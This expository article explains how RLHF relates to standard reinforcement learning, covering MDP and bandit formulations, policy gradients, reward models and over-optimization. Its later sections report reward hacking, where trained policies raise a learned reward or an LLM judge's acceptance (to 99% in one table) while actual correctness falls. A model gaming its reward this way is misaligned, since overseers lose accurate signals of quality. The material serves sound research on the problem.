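# The technical relationship between RLHF and standard reinforcement learning

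## Reinforcement learning, language models and how RLHF combines them

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) extends it to goals that nobody can write down as a formula, such as writing a good summary or giving a helpful answer. People compare samples of the program's behaviour, a neural network learns to predict which sample they will prefer, and that network's scores serve as the reward. Most RLHF today trains large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT.

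RLHF looks like ordinary RL with an unusual source of reward, but that description fits some parts of the method better than others. Checking it requires some vocabulary from both fields.

### The standard problem

RL researchers usually state their problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Part 1* of OpenAI's online introduction to the field lists five components of an MDP: a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$, a transition function $P$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution $\rho_0$ over starting states. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

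Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* uses a thermostat that has to hold a room at 70°F as a first example of reinforcement learning. The state is the temperature, the two actions are turning the heater on and off, and the transitions are the physics of the room. The reward might be one point for every minute the room stays close to the target.

A policy is the rule that gives each action a probability in each state, written $\pi(a\mid s)$. Running the policy from a starting state to the end produces a rollout, which RL texts also call a trajectory or an episode. The probability of a rollout of $T$ steps is the product of everything that happened along the way:

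$$\rho_0(s_0)\;\cdot\;\pi(a_0\mid s_0)\,P(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)\;\cdot\;\pi(a_1\mid s_1)\,P(s_2\mid s_1,a_1)\;\cdots\;\pi(a_{T-1}\mid s_{T-1})\,P(s_T\mid s_{T-1},a_{T-1})$$

The total reward of a rollout is its return, and the aim of RL is to find the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\cdots+\gamma^{T-1}r_{T-1}\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. *RL Basics* gives the rule of thumb that a learner with discount $\gamma$ looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead, so $\gamma=0.99$ means roughly 100 steps. With $\gamma=1$ all rewards count equally, which works as long as every rollout ends.

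Almost every algorithm also uses two other quantities, value and advantage. The value of a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the expected return from that state onward under the policy. The advantage of an action is how much its expected return exceeds the state's value, or $A^\pi(s,a)=Q^\pi(s,a)-V^\pi(s)$, where $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ and then following the policy. Suppose the room is at 65°F, and the total reward from there is 8 if the heater goes on and 3 if it stays off. Under an untrained policy that picks each action half the time, the state's value is 5.5. Switching the heater on therefore has an advantage of +2.5, and leaving it off has an advantage of −2.5.

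### Learning from sampled rollouts

Policy-gradient methods adjust the parameters $\theta$ of the policy directly, in the direction that raises expected return. The simplest of them is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. As *The REINFORCE Algorithm* sets it out, the learner runs a complete episode, computes the return $G_t$ from each step onward, and updates

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\alpha\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,G_t$$

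where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Actions that preceded a high return become more probable.

The formula follows from the rollout probability above. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum in which only the policy terms depend on $\theta$, so the transition terms vanish on differentiation. The learner therefore needs no model of the environment. It also does not need to differentiate the reward, which enters the formula only as a number. Both facts make the method usable on text, where the reward may be a person's opinion or a separate program's output.

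The thermostat example also shows why practitioners rarely use raw returns. Suppose the policy has a single parameter $\theta$, the probability of switching the heater on is $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and training starts at $\theta=0$ with $\alpha=0.1$. The gradient of the log-probability is +0.5 for "on" and −0.5 for "off". A rollout with the heater on raises $\theta$ by $0.1\times0.5\times8=0.4$. A rollout with it off lowers $\theta$ by 0.15, which makes the worse action more likely only because its return was positive. The two updates average +0.125, which is the right direction, but individual updates are noisy. If the advantages of +2.5 and −2.5 replace the returns, every rollout raises $\theta$ by 0.125, so the average stays the same and the noise disappears. In general, subtracting any baseline that depends only on the state does not change the expected update. Many algorithms train a second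 network, called the value model or critic, to supply that baseline.

REINFORCE is on-policy because its formula is an average over rollouts from the current policy. After each update, the old rollouts are, strictly speaking, out of date. Off-policy methods learn from samples that a different policy produced, such as an earlier version of the current policy, and have to correct for the mismatch or tolerate it.

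### A language model as a policy

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or word fragments) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, write the probability of a whole text as a product of these predictions:

$$\rho(x_0\cdots x_{n-1})=\prod_{0\le k<n}\rho(x_k\mid x_0\cdots x_{k-1})$$

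Given the beginning of a text as a prompt $x$, the same network defines a distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over responses $y$ that continue it. This distribution is a policy in the RL sense, and the network directly provides the log-probabilities that REINFORCE needs. However, the thermostat had only two actions, while GPT-2, the model that Ziegler and colleagues used, samples each token from a vocabulary of 50,257.

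The starting point differs too. A control policy usually begins at random, whereas a language model has already learned to predict the next token on a vast amount of text and writes fluently before any RL. What it lacks is the right goal. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, point out that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They closed the gap in GPT-3, a model from OpenAI with up to 175 billion parameters, by a pipeline of three stages that became the standard account of RLHF:

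1. Supervised fine-tuning. Contractors wrote examples of good responses, and the model learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. Reward modelling. For about 33,000 prompts, labelers ranked between four and nine responses from the models. A network with 6 billion parameters, the reward model, learned to give the preferred responses higher scores.
3. Policy optimization. The fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 further prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and PPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits the size of each update, adjusted the policy. A KL penalty charged the policy for drifting from the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from the first stage.

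The last two stages can be repeated by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's outputs, although most of the comparison data in this project came from the supervised models. Labelers preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. These results reflect the whole pipeline, not just the RL stage, but as expected, labelers preferred the supervised model to GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, and preferred the model after PPO to both.

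### From simulated robots to text

Before RLHF was applied to language models, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train agents on Atari games and simulated robots while hiding the score from them. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A reward network learned from their choices while the agent trained on the network's current predictions. Only the reward was missing from an otherwise ordinary MDP, since the simulator still supplied the states and the agent's actions still affected which state came next.

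With 700 comparisons per task, agents trained on the learned reward did nearly as well as agents trained on the true one on eight robotics tasks. On Atari, with 5,500 comparisons per game, they did about as well as ordinary RL on some games and clearly worse on others. On the racing game Enduro, they did better than a standard RL algorithm given the true score, because the labelers rewarded partial progress in overtaking. For both kinds of task, each curve for real human feedback comes from a single run, so small gaps between curves mean little. Perhaps the more telling result is that a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward function, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

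When an agent starts from scratch, its random exploration visits too few situations for the comparisons to be informative. A follow-up paper, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), addressed this by first training the agent to imitate human demonstrations and then improving on them with a learned reward. RLHF for language models follows the same order.

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to text in 2019, using a 774-million-parameter GPT-2. The model learned from 5,000 comparisons to continue passages in a given style, and labelers preferred its continuations to those of the untuned model 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, using nearly 65,000 comparisons. People preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter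 model's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times larger. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which explained part of this preference, and controlling for length lowered their scores by about five points. InstructGPT then applied the same procedure to the whole range of requests that customers sent to OpenAI.

### Recipes in 2026

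Human preferences have since become one source of reward among several. The main addition is the verifiable reward, which a program computes without a learned reward model, for instance by checking a math answer or running unit tests. Lambert traces this change through published training recipes. Tülu 3, from 2024, was trained on about a million instruction examples, then on about a million preference pairs, and finally with a small RL run on about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek R1 instead emphasized RL, with a large stage on reasoning problems with checkable answers. It used reward models for general preferences only in a final, mixed RL stage.

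By 2026, several developers were training a set of specialist models, each with its own supervised data and extensive RL, and then merging their skills into one student model by multi-teacher on-policy distillation. In this method, the student learns from the specialists on text it generates. Kimi K3 had nine specialists, and Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4 had more than ten each. Lambert notes that laboratories are far from unanimous about this approach, and that the developers of the most complex models do not release full details of their training, so the public recipes may not be typical of the closed ones.

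A verifiable reward, such as a unit test, is much closer to the score of a game in standard RL than a reward model is, because it applies a fixed rule and doesn't have to estimate human judgment. Training with verifiable rewards shares RLHF's policy update and hardware problems, so what engineers learn about these usually applies to RLHF as well, but findings about the reward itself do not.

### Three meanings of "special case"

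In its broad sense, RLHF covers any task in which human comparisons supply the reward, such as learning to do a backflip. The term now usually has a narrower sense, the fine-tuning of a language model by the pipeline above. Some apparent disagreements come from mixing the two senses. Christiano and colleagues wrote that once the learned network supplies rewards, what remains is "a traditional reinforcement learning problem". Lambert, writing about language models, concludes that "the actual implementation is very distinct from traditional RL". Both can be right, partly because they have different tasks in mind and partly because Christiano and colleagues are describing the form of the problem, while Lambert is describing the practice.

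RLHF is formally a special case of RL if its objective can be written as the expected return of a Markov decision process (MDP), with specified states, actions, transitions, reward and starting distribution. There is more than one way to do this for text. Stiennon and colleagues treat each token as a time step, with $\gamma=1$ and a reward from the reward model only for the complete summary. Ouyang and colleagues describe a "bandit environment", a one-step problem in which the whole response is a single action. The KL penalty needs care under either description because it depends on the policy's own probabilities, whereas an MDP's reward function does not.

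Theorems about how fast an RL algorithm converges, or how many samples it needs, concern the reward in the MDP. In RLHF that reward is an estimate of what people prefer, so a proof that the policy comes close to the maximum applies to the reward model's scores, not necessarily to people's actual preferences. Ziegler and colleagues saw this difference in practice. Their summarization models, trained on 60,000 comparisons, mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The RL had worked by the measure it was given, and labelers rated the summaries highly, possibly because copying is a quick sign that a summary is accurate.

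In 2017, the usual reinforcement learning algorithms and systems worked almost unchanged for RLHF. Christiano and colleagues used two standard policy-gradient algorithms with their usual settings, adjusting only one parameter, which governs exploration, because the reward kept changing during training. Their Atari runs took about a day on a machine with a single graphics card and cost about $25 in compute. Language models required more changes. Stiennon and colleagues gave the value model its own parameters so that its early updates would not damage what the policy had learned in pretraining. The value model and the reward model were each as large as the policy. With the reference model, one training run involves four large networks, and the policy has to generate each response token by token before the reward model can score it.

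## Text generation as a Markov decision process or a bandit

Stiennon and colleagues describe text generation token by token, while Ouyang and colleagues describe it as a bandit problem. Both descriptions fit the same algorithm, PPO, because a response is a sequence of token choices, and one can treat each choice as an action or the whole sequence as a single action.

### Two ways to count actions

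*CPGD* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) formulates text generation both as a token-level MDP, in which each token is an action, and as a response-level contextual bandit, in which the prompt is the context.

| | Token-level MDP | Bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A prompt $x$ from the training set | A prompt $x$ from the training set |
| State | The prompt and the tokens so far, $(x, y_{<t})$ | The prompt $x$ |
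| Action | The next token, $y_t$ | The whole response, $y$ |
| Transition | Appends the token to the state | None, because the episode ends after one action |
| Policy | $\pi(y_t\mid x, y_{<t})$ | $\pi(y\mid x)$ |
| Reward | One per token, usually zero until the last | One for the response, $R(x,y)$ |
| Steps per episode | The number of tokens in the response | 1 |

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) gives an example with the prompt "The color of the sky". In the token-level MDP, the policy picks "is", the state becomes "The color of the sky is", and the policy then picks "blue". In the bandit, the policy picks "is blue" as a single action.

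Lambert uses the bandit description when he lists the changes from standard RL to RLHF, and one item on his list is "No state transitions exist." Of the six differences in his table, two hold whether the action is a token or a whole response: RLHF starts from a pretrained model instead of a random policy, and a learned model supplies the reward. The other four follow from treating the response as the action. In RLHF, there are typically no state transitions, the action is a whole response instead of a single environment action, each response gets one undiscounted reward instead of the reward standard RL often gives at each step, and an episode often has one step instead of several.

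Treating each token as an action restores the transitions and multi-step episodes. Lambert notes that a response does not determine the next prompt, which comes from a dataset, whereas a thermostat's decision affects later temperatures. This is consistent with the token-level view, which Lambert also describes in *Lecture 3* of his course, where appending a token is the transition.

*One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) goes further and calls it a misconception to equate the RLHF objective with the general RL objective, on the grounds that in RLHF no action affects the next state. This is true if an action is a whole response, but not if it is a single token, since each token becomes part of the context for every later one. The paper's derivation does establish that, under certain conditions, the policy gradient is the same either way.

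### Why the gradients agree

Because a response's probability is a product over its tokens, its log-probability is a sum:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

In the bandit, REINFORCE multiplies the gradient of this log-probability by the reward:

$$g_{\text{bandit}}=R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

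In the token-level MDP, it multiplies each token's gradient by the return from that token onward:

$$g_{\text{token}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}G_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$$

If the only reward comes at the end and there is no discounting, $G_t=R(x,y)$ for every token, so the two gradients are equal for every sampled response, not just on average.

Treating tokens as separate actions does not itself make the gradient noisier. Jang (2026) had claimed that it does, but withdrew the claim in *AlphaGo Podcast Errata*. Long responses give noisier gradients under both the MDP and bandit descriptions, because the variance of a sum of $T$ token terms includes $T(T-1)/2$ covariances, so in the worst case it grows with the square of the length.

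Discounting would break the equality. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a response of 1,000 tokens, the first token's return would be about 0.004% of the final reward, and longer responses would earn less than equally good short ones. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey by Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), reports that nearly all frameworks for training language models set $\gamma=1$. It suggests that a lower value might be a simple, little-explored way to control length.

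### A two-token example

Suppose every response has two tokens from the vocabulary {a, b}. The policy picks "a" first with probability 0.6, and after "a" it picks "b" with probability 0.5. The response "ab" earns a reward of 1, and every other response earns 0.

The value is 0.5 after "a" and 0 after "b", because no continuation of "b" can succeed. The value at the start is $0.6\times0.5=0.3$. In the bandit, the advantage of a response is its reward minus 0.3. In the token-level MDP, the advantage of each token is the change in value it causes, with the final reward used as the value after the last token.

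| Response | Probability | Reward | Response advantage | First token's advantage | Second token's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ab | 0.3 | 1 | +0.7 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| aa | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| b, then either token | 0.4 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

In every row the token advantages add up to the response advantage. This is a general result for text. Because the next state is certain once the policy has picked a token, an undiscounted advantage is, as Lambert writes it, the reward plus the next state's value minus the current state's value. When these are added along a response, the intermediate values cancel:

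$$\sum_{t}\left[r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)\right]=R-V(s_0)$$

The breakdown is useful for a response like "aa", where the first token was correct and the second was a mistake. The bandit formulation assigns both tokens an advantage of −0.3, so this sample makes the correct first token less likely. Samples of "ab" offset this error on average, but the updates are noisier.

We can measure the noise by making the probability that the first token is "a" depend on one parameter, its log-odds, as in the thermostat example. The gradient of the log-probability is then +0.4 for "a" and −0.6 for "b". Response advantages give a gradient estimate of +0.28 after "ab", −0.12 after "aa" and +0.18 after a response that starts with "b". Token advantages give +0.08 when the response starts with "a" and +0.18 when it starts with "b". Both sets of estimates average +0.12, but the variance with response advantages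 is 0.0264, eleven times the 0.0024 with token advantages.

These figures use exact values. A real value model has to estimate them, and a poor estimate can lose much of the benefit.

### Baselines, clipping and rewards for single tokens

The token-level description adds a separate baseline for each token, which PPO obtains from its value model. Algorithms without a value model compute one advantage per response and, in Lambert's description, "broadcast" it to all tokens. GRPO, for example, computes this advantage by comparing the response's score with the average score of several responses to the same prompt.

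Clipping also depends on the unit of action. PPO limits an update by clipping the importance ratio, which is the probability of a sample under the policy being trained divided by its probability under the policy that produced it. The ratio for a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If training makes each of 500 tokens 1% more likely, every token's ratio is 1.01, which is inside a clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, but the response's ratio is $1.01^{500}$, or about 145, which is far outside it. Clipping tokens and clipping responses are different algorithms, even when the unclipped gradients agree. Liu and colleagues, who trained with verifiable rewards, derive their method for whole responses, but their implementation clips each token separately.

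The token-level MDP also allows a reward after any token. Most RLHF programs based on PPO use this, because they apply the KL penalty at each token and add the reward model's score at the last one. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, call the result an "interesting contradiction" because the reward model scores complete responses, as in a bandit, while the value function and the optimization work on tokens.

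When rewards also arrive before the final token, the two gradients are no longer identical for each sample. Jang shows that the bandit version multiplies every token's gradient by the total reward, including rewards that came before that token and that it could not have affected. The token-level version leaves these earlier rewards out, which lowers the gradient's variance. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) makes a related criticism, that the bandit description allows no feedback on individual token choices.

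Good rewards for individual tokens are hard to find, because whether an answer is helpful or a program passes its tests usually depends on the whole text. Jang says this is why laboratories score complete responses, and adds that per-token rewards are often misspecified.

### Could token rewards save samples?

Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024) argue in *DPO Meets PPO* that a learner with a reward for each token needs far fewer samples than one with only a reward for the whole response. Their proof concerns a single prompt, a vocabulary of $A$ tokens and responses of $H$ tokens. The reward for a response is its log-probability under a strong language model $\pi^*$, and the reward for a token is its log-probability under $\pi^*$ given the text before it. The learner submits responses, sees their rewards and looks for the best response.

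With one reward per response, the learner may have to try all $A^H$ responses. With a reward per token, Zhong and colleagues put the number at $A^{\min(\xi+1,H)}$. They define $\xi$ by assuming that at least one response has a probability of $A^{-\xi}$ or more under $\pi^*$. They expect $\xi$ to be much smaller than $H$, because a strong model concentrates its probability on good responses.

Token rewards reduce the number of samples needed because they let the learner discard bad prefixes. Each reward is a log-probability, which is never positive, so the total reward of a prefix can only fall as the text grows. Once a prefix is less probable than $A^{-\xi}$, none of its continuations can be the best response, and the learner can skip them all. With a vocabulary of 10 tokens, responses of length 8 and $\xi=2$, the formulas give 100 million samples without token rewards and 1,000 with them.

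The second figure seems too low, because the proof allows for at most $A^{\xi+1}$ stopping points in the whole tree of prefixes, but a single probable response can have bad branches at each of its $H$ positions. A safe bound is therefore $H$ times larger, or 8,000 in this example, which is still a large saving.

A bigger limitation is that the proof assumes token rewards that are exact, add up to the reward for the response and are never positive. Human preferences need not work like this. A strong argument can make up for a clumsy opening, so the learner cannot always safely discard the opening. The figure of $A^H$ also assumes that the reward for one response carries no information about similar ones, whereas a neural network generalizes between them. The proof shows how valuable accurate token rewards would be for search, but not whether anyone can get them.

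A second theorem in the paper covers rewards learned from comparisons. It bounds how far the resulting policy falls short of the best one, assuming the reward is a linear function of known features. The bound is useful only if the data covers the kinds of responses that the best policy would produce.

Zhong and colleagues took token rewards from a model trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. They rewarded each token according to how much more likely the DPO model made it than the reference model did, added a score for the whole response, and trained with PPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of conversational ability, the length-controlled win rate was 27.0%, compared with 19.5% for ordinary PPO. On Arena-Hard, the style-controlled rate was 20.3%, compared with 16.2%. These results are encouraging, but the comparison doesn't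 isolate the effect of spreading the reward over tokens, because the new method also uses a second trained model to compute that reward.

### An unusually simple environment

In most RL problems, the learner has to discover how its environment behaves. Sun and van der Schaar compare nine kinds of task and list the transitions as unknown for Atari games, Dota 2, StarCraft and robotics, but known for board games, training on reasoning problems and RLHF. When a language model writes text, each transition appends a token to the text so far, so all the randomness in a response comes from the policy. *Hybrid Preference Optimization for Alignment* (2024) calls this structure a deterministic contextual MDP and studies a more general RL problem that includes it as a special case.

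The state in the token-level MDP is also unusually complete because it contains the entire history, so the Markov property holds automatically. The property can fail only if the system shortens a long context, for example by cutting off early tokens or replacing them with a summary. A Dota 2 player, by contrast, sees only part of the game and has to remember or guess the rest.

Because each state contains its own history, there is only one way to reach it, and the states form a tree. By contrast, a room can reach 68°F by many routes, and a thermostat can combine data from all of them. The number of states also grows quickly with the length of the text. With the 128,000-token vocabulary of Meta's Llama 3, there are about $10^{51}$ possible ten-token responses. A learner can't store a separate value for each prefix, so it has to rely on the network to generalize from similar ones.

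Training can also restart from any point, with no extra work, by using a partial response as the prompt. A physical robot cannot return to the middle of a fall to try a different movement. Sampling several continuations from the prefix "a" in the example above gives a direct estimate of that prefix's value without a value model.

Yang and colleagues describe several methods for reasoning tasks that use this. R³ first starts the model near the end of a worked solution, then moves the starting point back step by step. FR3E restarts from the positions where the policy is least certain about the next token, an idea from Go-Explore, an exploration technique in standard RL. TreePO generates several branches from a shared prefix and reuses the computation for that prefix, which reduces the total computation needed for generation by up to 43%.

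All this holds only while the policy writes all the text. Tool outputs and user replies reintroduce transitions that the program cannot compute in advance.

### The difficulties that remain

This setting avoids several standard problems of RL. The learner does not need to explore how the environment works, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) names this as the main appeal of the bandit formulation. The learner also faces no hidden state and no random events outside its control.

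The action space is still large under either description. Sun and van der Schaar estimate that there are about 10 actions in an Atari game, 100 in a board game, a million in Dota 2 and $10^{26}$ in StarCraft. In the Markov decision process, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens is within that range, but the policy chooses from it hundreds or thousands of times per response. In the bandit, the policy chooses only once, from a set of responses too large to list. Pretraining makes both problems manageable because it has already given almost all of these possibilities a negligible probability.

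Rewards are also still sparse. A single score for a long response gives little indication of which tokens raised or lowered it, and treating the response as one action adds no information. The policy controls the episode's length. In most RL tasks the environment determines when an episode ends, but a language model ends its response by producing a special token. It can therefore learn to write longer or shorter responses if those receive higher rewards.

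Exploration is hardest when success requires a long chain of correct steps. If each of 100 steps succeeds with probability 0.95, only about 0.6% of responses get every step right. With an all-or-nothing verifiable reward, a batch may contain no successes, and the policy then learns nothing from the reward. A reward model in RLHF gives every response a graded score, so the policy can improve even from a batch of mediocre responses, provided that the reward model ranks them correctly.

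## Replacing the environment's reward with a learned reward model

What the policy learns in RLHF depends on how well the reward model ranks responses, including kinds of response that no person has compared.

### From comparisons to scores

Developers train a reward model in four steps:

1. Sample responses. A language model, usually the supervised model from which RL will start, writes two or more responses to each prompt.
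2. Collect choices. A person reads the responses to a prompt and picks the better one, or ranks them all. Each resulting pair has a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$.
3. Attach a scalar output. The reward model starts out as a language model. A small added linear layer turns the network's internal state at the last token of the response into one number, the score $r_\phi(x,y)$.
4. Fit the scores to the choices. Training adjusts the parameters $\phi$ so that chosen responses score higher than rejected ones.

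The fourth step needs a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, in which the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two scores:

$$P(y_c\succ y_r\mid x)=\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of this probability:

$$\mathcal{L}(\phi)=-\log\sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_c)-r_\phi(x,y_r)\big)$$

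Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the model assigns this choice a probability of 69%, and the loss is about 0.37. If the person had chosen the other response, the loss would be 1.17 and the correction to the scores would be more than twice as large. Adding 5 to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss.

The reward model's loss compares only responses to the same prompt, so training determines the scores only up to an additive constant for each prompt. A poem that scores 2 isn't necessarily better than a proof that scores 1. Because the constant depends only on the prompt, it acts like a baseline and does not bias the policy gradient, but it adds noise unless the algorithm removes it. GRPO removes it exactly by subtracting the average score of a group of responses to the same prompt, while PPO has to estimate it with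 a learned value model.

The Bradley–Terry model also restricts which preferences the scores can represent. If people prefer A to B 69% of the time and B to C 69% of the time, the two score differences add up to 1.6, so the model predicts that they prefer A to C 83% of the time. No set of scores can represent a cycle, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists cycles among the ways real preferences depart from a single scale, along with drift during labelling and dependence on context and framing.

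Ranking four to nine responses to a prompt, as in InstructGPT, yields 6 to 36 pairs, which are highly correlated because they share that prompt. Lambert explains in *Reward Modeling* that shuffling these pairs separately into the dataset makes the reward model overfit, so developers usually keep all the pairs from a prompt in one batch and average their losses. They also usually train for only one pass through the data to avoid overfitting.

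Some reward models are trained on correctness labels instead of comparisons. An outcome reward model predicts at every token whether the finished answer will be correct, and a process reward model scores each step of the reasoning. An outcome reward model resembles a value model in that both produce a number per token, but, as Lambert points out, it is trained on a fixed set of labelled answers, while a value model is trained on rollouts from the current policy.

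### How a learned reward differs from an environment's

In RLHF, a learned reward model replaces the part of the standard RL environment that returns rewards. The policy update stays the same, but the rewards it uses have different properties.

A learned reward model only estimates the reward, so it can be wrong. The thermostat's rule can't be, because it defines the reward as a point for each minute the room is close to 70°F. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter model on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story in each pair had received more votes. It was right on 79% of held-out pairs. Some of its errors are probably due to noise in the votes, which no model could predict.

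The reward model's estimates are also most accurate for responses similar to its training data. The comparisons it is trained on use responses from one policy, but RL then changes that policy. As Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) note in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, the reward model ends up scoring responses unlike any in its training data.

Developers can query a learned reward model as often as they like without asking a person. They can also retrain it on comparisons of the current policy's responses, whereas in standard RL, as Lambert notes, the reward is a fixed part of the environment that the agent's designer cannot change. Between retrainings, the policy is trained on an ordinary MDP with a fixed reward. Each retraining produces a new MDP with the same states and transitions but a different reward, so a proof of convergence for one MDP does not cover the sequence.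 The new reward model may also shift all the rewards for a given prompt by a constant, which makes the value model's predictions wrong until it has been trained on the new rewards.

### Over-optimization

Optimizing a policy against a fixed reward model almost always raises its scores from that model, but by people's actual standards the policy improves only at first and then often gets worse. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes this problem, which is called over-optimization. According to Lambert, the run seems healthy to a developer because the training reward keeps climbing, while results on downstream evaluations peak and then decline. Typical symptoms are verbose, confident-sounding answers that are no more helpful than before.

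The standard measurement is from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human labels would have been too expensive, so they used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as a "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses in place of humans. They then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy while tracking the gold model's score.

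They optimized in two ways. One was PPO without a KL penalty. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses, keeps the one that the proxy scores highest and trains nothing. They measured the distance from the starting policy as $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and found that these curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

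Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first and $\beta$ how fast the gains erode, and each method has its own values. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The RL curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns at about 2.7 times that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. They are less sure of the RL formula close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite.

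Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so their gains lasted longer. More comparisons also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Policy size mattered surprisingly little. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started higher, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

Random error in the proxy can make it overstate a gain, but cannot explain a decline. Suppose true quality varies between responses with a variance of 1, and the proxy adds independent, normally distributed error with a variance of 0.5. A response that scores 3 points above average is then, on average, only 2 points better, but a higher score still predicts a better response. Since the gold score fell, Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses outside the proxy's training data. For example, if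 longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

The gold model stood in for people, so the experiment leaves out another source of error, the difference between what labelers choose and what they want.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean law for the effect of the amount of data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the highest gold score a proxy can reach grows roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation when the labels were free of noise, and about 95% when a third of them were randomly flipped. Plain $\log M$ fitted equally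 well for the smallest proxy, so the exact formula is less certain than the finding that returns diminish steeply as data increases.

They also derive a limit on the gain in true reward, for a simplified model in which the quality of responses is normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma_R$:

$$\text{gain}\;\le\;\sigma_R\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\log(1+2pM)\}}$$

$K$ is the maximum KL divergence allowed for the policy, and $p$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt. The limit resembles the expected maximum of $n$ random draws, which grows only like $\sqrt{2\log n}$. The smaller term in the minimum sets the limit, so it makes sense to let the policy move further only as the logarithm of the amount of data grows. With $p=1$, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only about a quarter. The experiments reweighted or selected responses from a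 fixed pool and did not train a policy, so it is not yet known how well the law describes PPO.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) trained policies with either a learned reward or a verifiable one, using the same recipe for both. The policies were trained on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, using GRPO without a KL penalty. The learned reward came from an off-the-shelf language model acting as a judge, which saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The reward reflected how strongly the judge favoured "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the solution was right. The table gives results for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy on 200 held-out problems, before training and after 150 steps.

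| Source of reward | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 judge, 1.5 billion parameters | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| Llama 3.2 judge, 3 billion | 65% → 93% | 61% → 44% |
| Qwen2.5 judge, 3 billion | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
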